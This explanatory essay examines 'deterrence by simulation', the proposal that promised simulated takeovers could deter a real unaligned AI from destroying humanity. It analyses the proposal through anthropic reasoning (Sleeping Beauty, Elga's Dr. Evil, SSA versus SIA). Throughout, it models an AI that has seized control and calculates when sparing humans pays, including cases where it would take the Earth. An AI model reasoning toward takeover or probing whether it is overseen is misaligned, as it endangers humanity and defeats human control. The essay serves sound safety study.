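# Self-sampling, self-indication and updateless reasoning about whether a takeover AI is simulated

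## How simulated takeovers could deter a real one

Deterrence by simulation is a proposal for protecting humanity from a takeover AI, meaning an unaligned AI that has just gained control of its world and must decide whether to spare humanity. Humans would promise that if they instead manage to build a powerful aligned AI, one that shares their aims, they will later run many simulated takeovers. In a simulated takeover, an AI sees what a real takeover AI would see, and the simulators reward it or switch it off depending on how it treats the simulated humans. A real takeover AI could not tell whether it was in a simulation, so it would have a selfish reason to let real humans live.

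The promise can deter the real AI only through what the AI believes about its own situation, and philosophers disagree about what an agent in that situation should believe.

### The simulation hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we observe is a computer simulation, run by someone in a world outside it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the idea its modern form, argued for a weaker claim in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches technological maturity, mature civilisations almost never run simulations of their own history, or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

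Bostrom argues that, since a simulated person's experiences are just like a real person's, your probability of being simulated should equal the simulated share of the population. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10³² and 10³⁵ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to simulate all of that history in about a ten-millionth of a second. If only one civilisation in a hundred built such a computer, and each of those ran a thousand simulated histories with about as many people in each as in the real one, simulated people would outnumber real people by ten to one.

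In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" without naming a number. He thinks it has few practical implications for human beings and advises them to go on brushing their teeth, but adds that it may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do. One reason for the difference is that people have no idea what their simulators would want from them. The economist Robin Hanson once argued that people who might be simulated should live more for today, try to be entertaining and care less about others. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which sets out a simulation-based worldview for AI systems, cites Hanson to show that belief in a simulation does not by itself make anyone kinder. The belief also has to include the simulation's purpose. Some versions of the deterrence proposal supply that purpose through a public promise,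 which states the terms in advance where a future AI can read them.

### From a threat to a payment

Rolf Nelson seems to have proposed the first version in 2007, on the SL4 mailing list. Nelson imagined a rogue AI, unleashed by accident in 2040, whose only goal is to calculate some quantity C to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so. Someone alive in 2007 cannot prevent this, but they can publicly promise what they will do if a friendly AI arrives in 2040 instead. They will ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue one, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and run it until it thinks it is about to destroy mankind. If the copy goes ahead, they will shut it down before it can calculate C. If it relents and rewrites itself to be friendly, they will let it finish the calculation. The real rogue AI has read the internet,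 so it knows about the promise and cannot be sure that it is not the copy. The choice of goal matters because a calculation done inside a simulation is still a calculation, so the simulators can let this AI fully achieve its goal.

Nelson also kept a blog on the idea. In one entry, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he notes that the philosopher Adam Elga had already described a similar manoeuvre against a human villain. In another, he gives a numerical example of the AI version. Two builders toss a coin for the right to build the first powerful AI. Alice would build a friendly one. Bob would try to, but would instead produce a machine that cares only about its own reward signal. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will also build Bob's machine and feed it everything it would have seen had Bob won. For Bob's machine, ruling the world ruthlessly is worth 1, and ruling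 it while leaving people a reasonable freedom is worth 0.999. If it is ruthless inside Alice's simulation, it gets 0. Leniency is therefore worth 0.999 for certain, while ruthlessness is worth 1 only if the machine is real, so leniency is the better choice if the machine thinks the chance that it is simulated is more than one in a thousand.

Nelson based that probability on program length rather than a count of copies. He modelled the machine on AIXI, an idealised agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which weighs each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that would generate the agent's observations. Each extra bit halves the weight. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the machine will still be lenient if "I am in Alice's simulation" takes up to about ten more bits to write down than "I am real". Nelson thought the scheme more likely to fail than to work, and listed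 several kinds of AI that no such promise could deter, but he judged it worth trying given the stakes.

Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists it among the methods for limiting what an AI can do, alongside confining the AI to a box and setting tripwires for it. Bostrom's version doesn't require anyone to make a particular promise. Mature civilisations could simulate many young AIs that have not yet spread beyond one planet, using few of their resources. A young AI should therefore take seriously the possibility that it is simulated, and may act in ways it expects its simulators to reward.

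In Bostrom's account, whether the possibility of being simulated deters an AI from a takeover depends on how much the AI wants. An AI that values paperclips without limit, so that twice as many are twice as good, can fill the galaxies with them if it is real but can affect very few if it is simulated. It will therefore act as though it were real, even while thinking that it probably is not, because its choice makes much difference only if it is real. An AI that wants forty-five paperclips, or a fixed set of reward tokens, has no such reason to ignore the possibility that it is simulated. Bostrom concluded that an AI with modest goals might hold back from a takeover even when it had the power to carry one out.

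That left the greedy AIs, which are the more worrying kind. David Matolcsi proposed a way to deal with them in September 2024, in a post on the forum LessWrong replying to objections by the AI researcher Nate Soares. Under his proposal, the simulators would reward the simulated AI in their own world. In exchange for giving up one planet, Earth, a simulated AI that behaves as asked would receive ten planets in the real universe, to use more or less as it likes. An AI that values paperclips without limit would value these as much as any other ten planets.

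Under Matolcsi's proposal, an AI that takes over must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then alter its code so that it can never harm them and so that they live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation, and any attempt to find out counts as a breach. Afterwards it may conquer the rest of the universe. If its world turns out to be real, the restriction is already in place and Earth stays safe. An AI that breaks the terms inside a simulation gets no planets, though Matolcsi would let it keep running on a server, partly on ethical grounds and partly so that the offer does not amount to a threat.

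Ten planets is a round number, which Matolcsi expects the successful civilisation to adjust. The AI may lose more than the planet itself by sparing Earth if this delays its first space probes, since the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach every year. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach, and thinks enough people would pledge more than that to save their friends and families. The civilisation can also adjust the number of simulations. If alignment looks in hindsight to have been unlikely, it runs more of them, so that a takeover AI is still much more likely to be simulated than real. Matolcsi assumes that running more simulations will make the AI more confident that it is simulated, but theories of self-locating belief start to disagree at this step.

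### Doubt about where one is

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, and it can remain after every question about what the world is like has been answered. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about such a question of who, where or when. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a study of AI agents that simulate one another before they act, describes a case close to the takeover AI's, in which an agent could know that people are running simulations of it, and have a fairly complete picture of the world besides, and still not know whether it is one of the simulated agents.

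The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty thought experiment. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, and each waking feels the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

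Some philosophers answer one half, because the coin is fair and Beauty was sure on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking tells her nothing new about the coin. Others answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of all her wakings would follow heads, and she has no reason to think this waking is special. Both sides agree on how the experiment works, but disagree about whether a possible world should gain probability because it contains more wakings like the present one.

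A takeover AI is in much the same position as Sleeping Beauty, except that the odds are uneven and there are more possible wakings. It wakes once, in reality, if humans failed at alignment, and a great many times, always in a simulation, if they succeeded. General rules for setting credences in such cases are called anthropic assumptions, and the choice among them can change what an agent does as well as what it believes. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the example of a superintelligence that aims to make people happy and might do so by forcibly stimulating their brains. If it thought that someone might turn it off for this, it would have an incentive to look for a way without coercion.

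To choose an act, a takeover AI needs a decision theory as well as a credence that it is simulated. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are best in expectation. An AI that follows CDT estimates the effects of sparing humanity if the AI is real and if it is simulated, and weights each by its credence in that case. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome conditional on the AI choosing it. An AI with a thousand exact copies can expect them all to decide as it does, so under EDT its decision to spare humanity is evidence that they do the same, and it counts the effects of their decisions too.

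### A model with numbers

This can be modeled with two possible worlds. In the win world, humans align their AI and later run N simulated takeovers. In the loss world, one real AI takes over. Before accounting for what the AI observes, the win world has probability p and the loss world has probability 1 − p. If a real takeover AI spares humanity, it gives up c. If a simulated one does so, it receives r from outside the simulation. From here on, p = 0.01, N = 1,000, r = 10 planets and c = 1 planet. These figures are illustrative, and none has been measured. The planet amounts follow Matolcsi, and p is deliberately low to make the proposal harder to defend.

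| | The AI is real | The AI is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| It spares humanity | loses 1 planet | gains 10 planets |
| It does not | loses nothing | gains nothing |

This simplified model assumes that the AI values planets in proportion to their number, wherever they are, that it trusts the simulators to deliver the reward, and that nobody else runs simulations of takeovers for other reasons. Let q be the AI's credence that it is simulated. Under CDT, sparing humanity gains the AI 10q planets in expectation and loses it 1 − q, so it should spare humanity if q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In general the threshold is c/(r + c), so only the ratio of the reward, r, to the loss, c, matters.

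What p stands for needs more care, because "the win world" can mean two different things.

In the separate-worlds case, win and loss are alternative possibilities, and only one of them is actual. Suppose that the universe is small, that ours is the only civilisation in it, and that the outcome depends only on whether a certain training method produces an aligned AI. Then p is a degree of belief about whether the method works. Reality contains either a thousand simulated takeover AIs or one real one, but not both, so a takeover AI that learned whether the method had worked would know whether it was simulated.

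In the one-world case, both outcomes occur somewhere in one large reality. The universe might be large enough to contain many planets almost exactly like Earth, only some of which align their AI. Or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics might be right, so that history keeps branching and humans succeed in some branches. Here p is a proportion. Out of every hundred such civilisations, one wins and runs a thousand simulated takeovers, and ninety-nine lose, so there are a thousand simulated takeover AIs for every ninety-nine real ones. An AI could know all of this and still not know which of these AIs it was. If the universe is infinite, simple counting no longer works, so Bostrom uses a density instead. He takes the share of simulated observers within a sphere around some point and finds the value it approaches as the sphere grows.

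Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success may think that humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of branches. Or they may think that the outcome was settled long ago, the same way in nearly every branch, but not know which way. These two cases are easy to confuse, and confusing them can change the numbers.

Whether the proposal works depends on two remaining questions. The first is what value of q the takeover AI should assign under each view of self-locating belief, in each of the two cases, and whether that value is above or below one in eleven. The second is whether the AI needs q at all, or whether it could reach the same decision by choosing a single policy for itself and all its copies, without asking how likely it was to be simulated.

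## Equal credence among indistinguishable copies

A takeover AI could get its credence q from either of two main anthropic assumptions. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world, then reasons as if it were a random pick from the observers in that world, or from a narrower set of them called its reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it reasons as if it were a random pick from all the possible observers in its situation, so worlds with more of these observers gain probability. The assumptions differ in how they divide probability between worlds, but under both, if a single world contains several AIs with exactly the same evidence, each should think itself equally likely to be any of them. In the one-world case, this is enough to determine q.

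### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The best-known defence of this step is Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), which uses the human villain Nelson mentioned on his blog. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies, sends him a message that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate has exactly his experiences, including reading this message. The message adds that the Force will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders within ten minutes and torture it otherwise.

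Dr. Evil can't rule out being the duplicate by insisting that he knows who he is, because the duplicate remembers the same childhood and would mistakenly insist on the same thing. Elga compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car overnight, who knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he shouldn't conclude that it is one o'clock, since he would remember none at two either. Dr. Evil likewise can't tell from his memories whether he is the original. He should think it just as likely that he is the duplicate, so even if he cares only about himself, he should surrender to avoid the torture.

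The Force makes a threat, while Matolcsi's simulators offer a reward, but whether an agent should yield to threats is a separate question from what it should believe. Dr. Evil's certainty that the duplicate exists does bear on belief, and a takeover AI can be sure that simulated copies of it exist alongside real ones only in the one-world case.

Elga builds this limit into his principle, which he calls Indifference. He defines a centred world as a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it. The possible world specifies everything about what reality is like, and the mark specifies who one is and what time it is. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals could not tell their situations apart from the inside. Under Indifference, similar centred worlds deserve equal credence.

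Without the restriction to a single possible world, the principle would require you to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat, since a brain in a vat could have exactly your experiences. Elga calls that absurd. Two possible worlds can differ in plausibility, and an agent may have good reason to favor one before considering where it is within that world. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) applies the same restriction to the Sleeping Beauty case, using Indifference to give Beauty's two wakings after tails equal credence, but not to equate either with the waking after heads. In the separate-worlds case, Indifference likewise gives equal credence to being each of the thousand simulated AIs, but doesn't determine how likely being any of them is compared with being the real AI, which exists only if the win world does not.

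### The argument from a coin toss

Elga tries to derive the principle from ordinary reasoning about a coin, rather than from the mere lack of a reason to favour one copy. He does this in three stories about a man called Al, who knows in advance what the researchers plan to do.

In Duplication, researchers copy Al while he sleeps, and the next morning he and the duplicate wake in states that neither could tell apart. Toss and Duplication adds a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and make the duplicate however it lands, so the toss gives Al no reason to change his mind about who he is. It does give Elga a known probability to work from. He claims that three of Al's credences on waking should be 10 per cent:

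- his credence in heads;
- his credence in heads, given that he is Al;
- his credence in heads, given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Equal credence follows by arithmetic. HA stands for "heads, and I am Al", TD for "tails, and I am the duplicate", and so on. If the credence in heads is 10 per cent given that he is Al, then TA must be nine times as likely as HA. If it is also 10 per cent given HA or TD, then TD must be nine times as likely as HA too. TA and TD are therefore equally likely. Tails has a total credence of 90 per cent, so each gets 45 per cent. HA is a ninth of that, 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for HD.

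| | I am Al | I am the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Each column adds up to one half whatever the coin's bias, as long as both outcomes are possible.

Elga supports the controversial claim, the one about HA or TD, with a story he calls Coma. The researchers again toss the coin and make the duplicate, but let only one of the two wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma. If it lands tails, the duplicate wakes and Al goes into a coma. Whoever wakes can therefore say, "Either it was heads and I am Al, or it was tails and I am the duplicate."

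Elga argues that this person should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent. Al went to sleep knowing the coin's chance and knowing that someone would wake in exactly this state however it landed, so he learns nothing new about the toss by waking. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that he had escaped the coma and that the coin had therefore landed heads, despite its 10 per cent chance of doing so. But the duplicate, waking after tails with the same memories, would draw the same conclusion.

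### Whether the argument is circular

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept the rest of the derivation but reject Elga's claim about Coma. They think Al's information about the coin has changed, because he no longer knows who he is and has learned that his identity now matches how the coin landed. His beliefs about his identity therefore bear on his beliefs about the coin, and vice versa.

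Suppose that in Toss and Duplication Al has some credence a that he is Al. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads when he wakes in Coma should be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

If a is one half, the credence in heads after waking is 10 per cent, as Elga says, but if a is 0.9, it is 50 per cent. Only a value of one half gives 10 per cent, so Elga can say that waking leaves the credence in heads unchanged only if he has already assumed that Al is equally likely to be himself or the duplicate. Azhar and colleagues report that Elga, in an email exchange, suggested treating this disputed claim as a premise that needs no defence. They agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the premise appealing in its own right.

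One reason to find equal credence appealing is that the alternative conflicts with a known chance. If Al leans towards being the original, he will wake in Coma thinking that a coin outcome with only a 10 per cent chance probably happened, or at least giving it much more than 10 per cent credence, and he could have predicted this the night before. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, find that views which allow such a bias face general puzzles about deference to chance, although they are better at resisting sceptical conclusions. The circularity charge seems right as a criticism of the proof, but a biased AI would still have to explain why its credence conflicts with a known chance.

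Azhar and colleagues regard equal credence as very reasonable when nothing favours either copy. They agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, but deny that he is logically required to.

### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that Al should have any precise credence about who he is. He relies on a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. Someone wondering whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century faces uncertainty, because she has no such reason to settle on a number. Weatherson thinks Indifference turns uncertainty into risk without the evidence this would take, and so derives a precise guide to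 action from ignorance about who one is.

On this view, waking in Coma makes even the coin uncertain. Weatherson compares it to a race with six horses. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this, so she gives each number a probability of one in six, but she knows nothing about the horses. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won his bet. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won the race, so her view of the die should become as vague as her view of the horses. Al's view of the coin becomes vague in the same way once he knows that it landed heads if and only if he is Al.

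Weatherson represents a vague opinion by a range of probabilities. An agent can therefore treat two copies alike by giving each the same range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1, instead of exactly 0.5. But Al knows before he goes to sleep that whoever wakes will have a vague opinion about the coin, whichever way it landed, so it is odd for him to keep a precise opinion until then.

He also objects that Indifference leads to incoherence when there might be infinitely many copies. Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan, numbers them from zero, and writes each one's number on her left leg in ink she cannot see. He also makes them all immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and writes the number of wipes on the right leg. Morgan must then assign a probability to the claim that her left number is at least as large as her right. If the left number is 57, only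 58 values of the right number make the claim true and infinitely many make it false, so Indifference gives it probability zero. The same goes for any other left number. But if the right number is 68, only 68 values of the left number make the claim false, so its probability is one, and the same goes for any other right number. Morgan can't accept both sets of conditional probabilities and also keep the natural rule that if a claim has the same probability whatever some number turns out to be, it has that probability now.

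The problem also arises with finitely many actual copies, as long as the process that makes them could in principle go on forever. In Weatherson's other example, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. If it doesn't, he makes two duplicates and rolls once for both of them, and he keeps doubling the number of new duplicates until a six comes up. The next roll gives Odysseus a one-in-six chance of torture. But counting copies always gives more than one half, because two of the Odysseuses suffer if the process ends with three, four suffer if it ends with seven, and so on.

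Weatherson calls these cases persuasive but not decisive, and they have limited force against a takeover AI because a civilisation that runs a fixed, finite number of simulations doesn't create the paradox. An infinite universe may well create it, and the AI would then need something like Bostrom's density instead of a count.

### Whether any credence is compulsory

A more radical view is that, among copies in one world, every consistent set of credences is equally rational. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, points out that a coin toss is a physical process, so there are facts about it for a credence to match, but that no process assigns a person to one copy rather than another. In Coma, only one person wakes in each possible world, so the sleeper is uncertain only about which world is actual, and the coin's chance applies. In Toss and Duplication, both people wake, so each is also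 uncertain about which of the two they are. Adlam thinks Elga is not justified in carrying a credence over from the first case to the second.

In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes defends a version of equal credence by considering what your twin must think. If you lean towards believing you are the original, your twin, who has the same evidence, leans towards believing the same of themselves, so the two of you must disagree about who is who. Adlam replies that this disagreement is a problem only if there is one right answer for both of you to find.

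Adlam holds that the probabilities people assign in such cases measure how much they care about each copy. Imagine five copies of a woman, fed for a year in proportion to the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Before they can see their numbers, they must all make the same bet on which one they got. If they want to maximize their total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If they care more about the heavier copies, they should bet on 10, and neither aim is irrational. On this view, whether the simulators can deter a takeover AI depends on its values, and an AI that cared only about what its real copies gained could ignore them. But an AI that wants as many planets as possible, wherever they are, has no obvious reason to care about its copies so unequally.

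### Bostrom's wider principle

The simulation argument relies on a rule of this kind to set your probability of being simulated equal to the simulated share of the population. Bostrom calls it the bland indifference principle and limits it to cases where nothing about your experiences suggests that you are more or less likely than others to be simulated. Like Elga, he applies the rule only to the question of which observer you are, not to every choice between theories about the world.

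Bostrom's principle covers more cases than Elga's, because the observers need not have the same experiences. His analogy is a stretch of junk DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 30 per cent of people carry it, you should be 30 per cent confident that you do, even though no two people have the same mind. He adds that if people knew that nearly everyone was simulated, and they all bet on being simulated, nearly all of them would win. Adlam's objection also applies to this argument, since a bettor may not care how many others win.

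The wider principle's weak point is deciding which information is relevant. *Are You a Sim?*, also by Weatherson, gives the example of someone who knows that few people like spaghetti westerns but is quite confident that she does. She should rely on what she knows about her own tastes, not on the general proportion. Likewise, an AI can rely on the proportion of simulated observers only if it has no comparable information about itself.

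### The one-world case

In the one-world case, p is the share of civilisations that win, so for every civilisation there are, on average, pN simulated takeover AIs and 1 − p real ones. If an AI knows this and cannot tell which of them it is, its credence that it is simulated should be

q = pN / (pN + 1 − p).

With p at 0.01 and N at 1,000, the credence is 10/10.99, or about 0.91. Sparing humanity then gains the AI about nine planets in expectation, net of what it would lose if it is real. The credence would still be above the threshold of one in eleven if each winning civilisation ran only ten simulations. If only one civilisation in a million won, each winner would have to run about a hundred thousand simulations to reach the threshold.

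Bostrom's formula for the simulated share of observers is nearly the same, but it has 1 where this one has 1 − p. His has 1 because every civilisation in his argument, including the successful ones, has an early population that is not simulated. This one has 1 − p because the fraction p of civilisations that align their AI have no real takeover AI to count.

SIA gives 0.91 because all the AIs in this situation belong to one world, and there are no other possible worlds to weigh against it. SSA gives the same answer if the reference class contains only the AIs that see what a takeover AI sees. Adding humans to the class would not change the result here, since the AI knows it isn't human. Leaving out simulated AIs would change it, but only by assuming that the AI is real. The agreement also requires the AI to know p as a proportion. If it is unsure of the proportion, it has several possible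 worlds to weigh, and SSA and SIA can give different answers, as they do in the separate-worlds case.

An AI can depart far from equal credence before its choice changes. Suppose it is biased towards believing it is real, as Azhar and colleagues allow, and gives each real position w times the credence it gives each simulated one. Its credence that it is simulated stays above one in eleven until w reaches about 101.

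An AI with Weatherson's vague credences can often decide too. If there were one real AI and one simulated one, every probability in the ranges 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.8 would be above the threshold and so favour sparing humanity. In the example, with a thousand simulated AIs and ninety-nine real ones, it is enough if the AI never gives any copy less than a tenth of an equal share. Only a very wide range, such as 0 to 1, leaves the decision open, and the AI then needs a further rule. If it considers only the worst possible outcome, it will not spare humanity, because only sparing could lose it a planet. If it instead minimises its greatest possible regret, it will spare humanity, because the wrong choice would forgo one planet if it is real and ten if it is simulated.

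Elga was uneasy about how much depends on the number of copies. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation in advance with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and facing torture if it surrendered. The Force could have answered with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. A takeover AI might face a similar race, because other simulators could reward copies that refuse to spare humanity. In the example there are ninety-nine takeover AIs for every winning civilisation, and together they could probably run more simulations than it could. The model excludes this by assuming that nobody else simulates takeovers.

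The formula also assumes that the AI's evidence does not distinguish the real copies from the simulated ones. An AI that sees no flaw should exclude any simulation with a flaw it would notice, so N must count only the convincing simulations. In the example, ten convincing ones out of a thousand would be just enough. Elga's principle is stricter because it covers only AIs that could not tell their situations apart at all, and a winning civilisation is unlikely to reproduce every detail of a takeover it never saw, such as the engineers' names. To count simulations that differ in such details, the AI needs Bostrom's wider principle, and it must have no reason to think that the details it sees are more common in real takeovers than in simulated ones.

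Some philosophers would deny that a real AI and its perfectly simulated copies have the same evidence. Weatherson mentions Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence depends on what they know, and not just on how things seem to them. On that view, a person with hands may have evidence that a handless brain in a vat lacks, although everything feels the same to both. A real takeover AI could likewise have evidence that it controls a real planet. If it reasoned this way, it would not need to divide its credence between being real and being simulated, but its simulated copies would reason the same way and wrongly conclude that they were real.

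## The self-sampling assumption: credence tied to the odds of alignment

In the separate-worlds case, treating copies alike determines only how the AI divides its credence among the simulated AIs of the win world. The AI must still decide how likely the win world is, given that it faces a takeover decision. Under SSA, the number of AIs facing that decision does not by itself affect this probability.

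SSA starts from the ordinary, or prior, probability of each world, which Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines as the one an outsider would give it, ignoring the fact of their own existence. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, gives a formula for adjusting it. Let n be the number of observers in a world who share your evidence, and r the number who belong to your reference class. Your credence in that world is proportional to

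prior probability × n / r.

You calculate this for every possible world and scale the results so they add up to one. Only the share n/r can move your credence away from the prior, so containing more observers like you doesn't make a world more probable if the rest of the reference class grows in proportion.

### Why existing might be no news

SSA supports the answer of one half in the Sleeping Beauty case, where Beauty was already sure on Sunday that she would wake. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) describes a case in which you did not exist before the experiment. A machine creates one person in the first of a hundred numbered cells, then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops, and if it lands heads, the machine creates a new person in each of the other 99 cells. You wake in a cell and cannot see its number. Under SSA, you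 should be 50 per cent confident in heads, because someone would have woken like this either way. Then you step outside and see that you are in cell 1. That was certain if the coin landed tails, but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed heads, so your credence in heads should fall to 1/101.

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, uses a similar example to show that it is incoherent to stay at one half throughout, even though the coin is fair. Any number other than 1 would have proved that the coin landed heads. Since that finding would have raised your confidence in heads, finding a 1 has to lower it.

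This shows that the credence must fall, but not that it should start at one half. To support that starting point, Bostrom asks you to imagine waking in the dark after a coin toss in which heads had a one-in-a-thousand chance and would have created a million people. If worlds gained probability by containing more people, you would be about 99.9 per cent sure that the million existed before you had looked at anything. Yet nothing you can see makes it hard to believe that the likelier outcome happened and you are alone. The same inference would let a philosopher conclude without making any observations that the universe is crowded, which is the complaint behind the Presumptuous Philosopher objection to SIA.

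SSA is also useful in science. Astronomers measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, a few observers would get that reading through an illusion or a freak fluctuation even if the true figure were 3.1, so the fact that someone gets it isn't evidence for either figure. Bostrom uses SSA to explain why our own reading is still evidence for 2.7. If the true figure were 3.1, only a tiny share of observers would get our reading, and SSA makes that share the probability that we would. This is a good reason to want some such rule, but it doesn't favour SSA over SIA, which supports the same inference.

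### One per cent, however many simulations

Suppose that the takeover AI's reference class contains only the AIs that share its evidence. In the win world there are N of these, all simulated, so n and r are both N. In the loss world there is one, which is real, so n and r are both 1. The share is 1 in both worlds, and the prior stays as it was:

q = p = 0.01.

The AI should be 1 per cent confident that it is simulated, whether the civilisation in the win world runs one simulation or a million. With a million, its chance of being any particular copy is one in a hundred million.

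The AI's 1 per cent credence that it is simulated is well below the threshold of one in eleven. By sparing humanity, it would gain a tenth of a planet in expectation and lose 0.99 of one, so under CDT it takes the Earth. Matolcsi's remedy for poor odds of alignment, which is to run more simulations, does not help here. The civilisation would have to offer a larger reward instead. A credence of 1 per cent is enough if the reward is more than 99 planets, so a single simulation offering a hundred planets would deter this AI, while a million offering ten each would not. If the reward stays at ten, the proposal works only on an AI that thinks humanity had a better than one-in-eleven chance of solving alignment.

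In the one-world case, the same N and p give the AI a credence of 0.91 that it is simulated, including under SSA. The two cases differ because SSA treats the AI as a random pick within a world, never across worlds. In the one-world case, there are a thousand simulated AIs for every ninety-nine real ones, so the pick is usually simulated. In the separate-worlds case, the pick is always simulated in the win world and always real in the loss world, so the only uncertainty is about which world is actual, and counting AIs does not help resolve it.

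Intermediate cases show how an AI's credence under SSA that it is simulated rises with the size of the universe. Suppose each civilisation has an independent 1 per cent chance of aligning its AI, and each that succeeds runs a thousand simulations. With two civilisations, the credence is about 2 per cent. With ten, it is about 9.5 per cent, just over the threshold. With a hundred it is 59 per cent, and with a thousand it is 90 per cent. The credence rises because a larger universe is more likely to contain at least one civilisation that succeeds, and once there is one, simulated AIs easily outnumber real ones.

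The size of the universe matters only if its civilisations can have different outcomes. If they all rely on the same training method, and the 1 per cent is the chance that the method works, then either all of them succeed at alignment or all of them fail. An AI that follows SSA should then have the same credence that it is simulated whether the universe contains one such civilisation or a billion. It therefore needs to know why alignment was unlikely, as well as how unlikely it was.

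### A wider reference class

The class might also include humans, other AIs and their successors. Write R_W for its size in the win world and R_L for its size in the loss world. The weights of the two worlds are then

pN / R_W and (1 − p) / R_L,

and the AI's credence that it is simulated is the first weight divided by the sum of both. Suppose that an aligned civilisation flourishes for a long time, so that R_W is 10¹⁵, while R_L is only 10¹¹, roughly the number of people who have lived so far. With p at 0.01 and N at 1,000, the weights are 10⁻¹⁴ and 9.9 × 10⁻¹². The credence is 1/991, or about 0.1 per cent, and the simulators would have to offer more than 990 planets.

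This is a version of the Doomsday argument, which applies SSA to the human race. In Bostrom's example, about 60 billion people were born before you, and the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. You start out 5 per cent confident in the smaller number. If you are a random pick from all humans, you are a thousand times more likely to have your place in the birth order with a total of 200 billion than with 200 trillion, so your confidence in the smaller number should rise to 98 per cent.

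For the takeover AI, the loss world corresponds to early doom. The win world's population is ten thousand times larger, which divides its odds by ten thousand, but it also contains a thousand times as many AIs in this AI's position, which multiplies its odds by a thousand. The odds of the win world therefore fall tenfold, from 1:99 to 1:990.

With a wide class, the number of simulations matters again. A hundred thousand of them would bring the credence to about 9 per cent, and ten million would bring it to 91 per cent. These figures assume that the simulated humans don't count as members of the class. If each simulation contained ten billion people who did count, every new simulation would also enlarge the class, and the credence could never rise much above 9 per cent, which is roughly the threshold.

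An even wider class can remove the penalty. Suppose both worlds also contain 10²⁰ alien observers in the class. The class is then almost the same size in each world, so its size cancels out, and the credence is 91 per cent with only a thousand simulations. Bostrom similarly thinks the Doomsday argument fails if there are many other civilisations in the universe.

The Doomsday argument also weakens one of the reasons for preferring SSA, which is that SSA avoids inferring a crowded universe by reasoning alone. SSA can lead someone to infer an early end to humanity in the same way. Carlsmith argues that both assumptions produce extreme confidence in some cases, SIA by favouring worlds with many observers when you don't know which observer you are, and SSA by favouring worlds with few observers when you do know.

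### Who belongs to the class

Carlsmith objects that nothing seems to make one reference class the right one. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. You find that you are human. Your credence in heads should be 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 1/2 if they don't. He wonders what would rule out a class made up of himself, Winston Churchill, some distant aliens and the pigs that acted in the film *Babe*.

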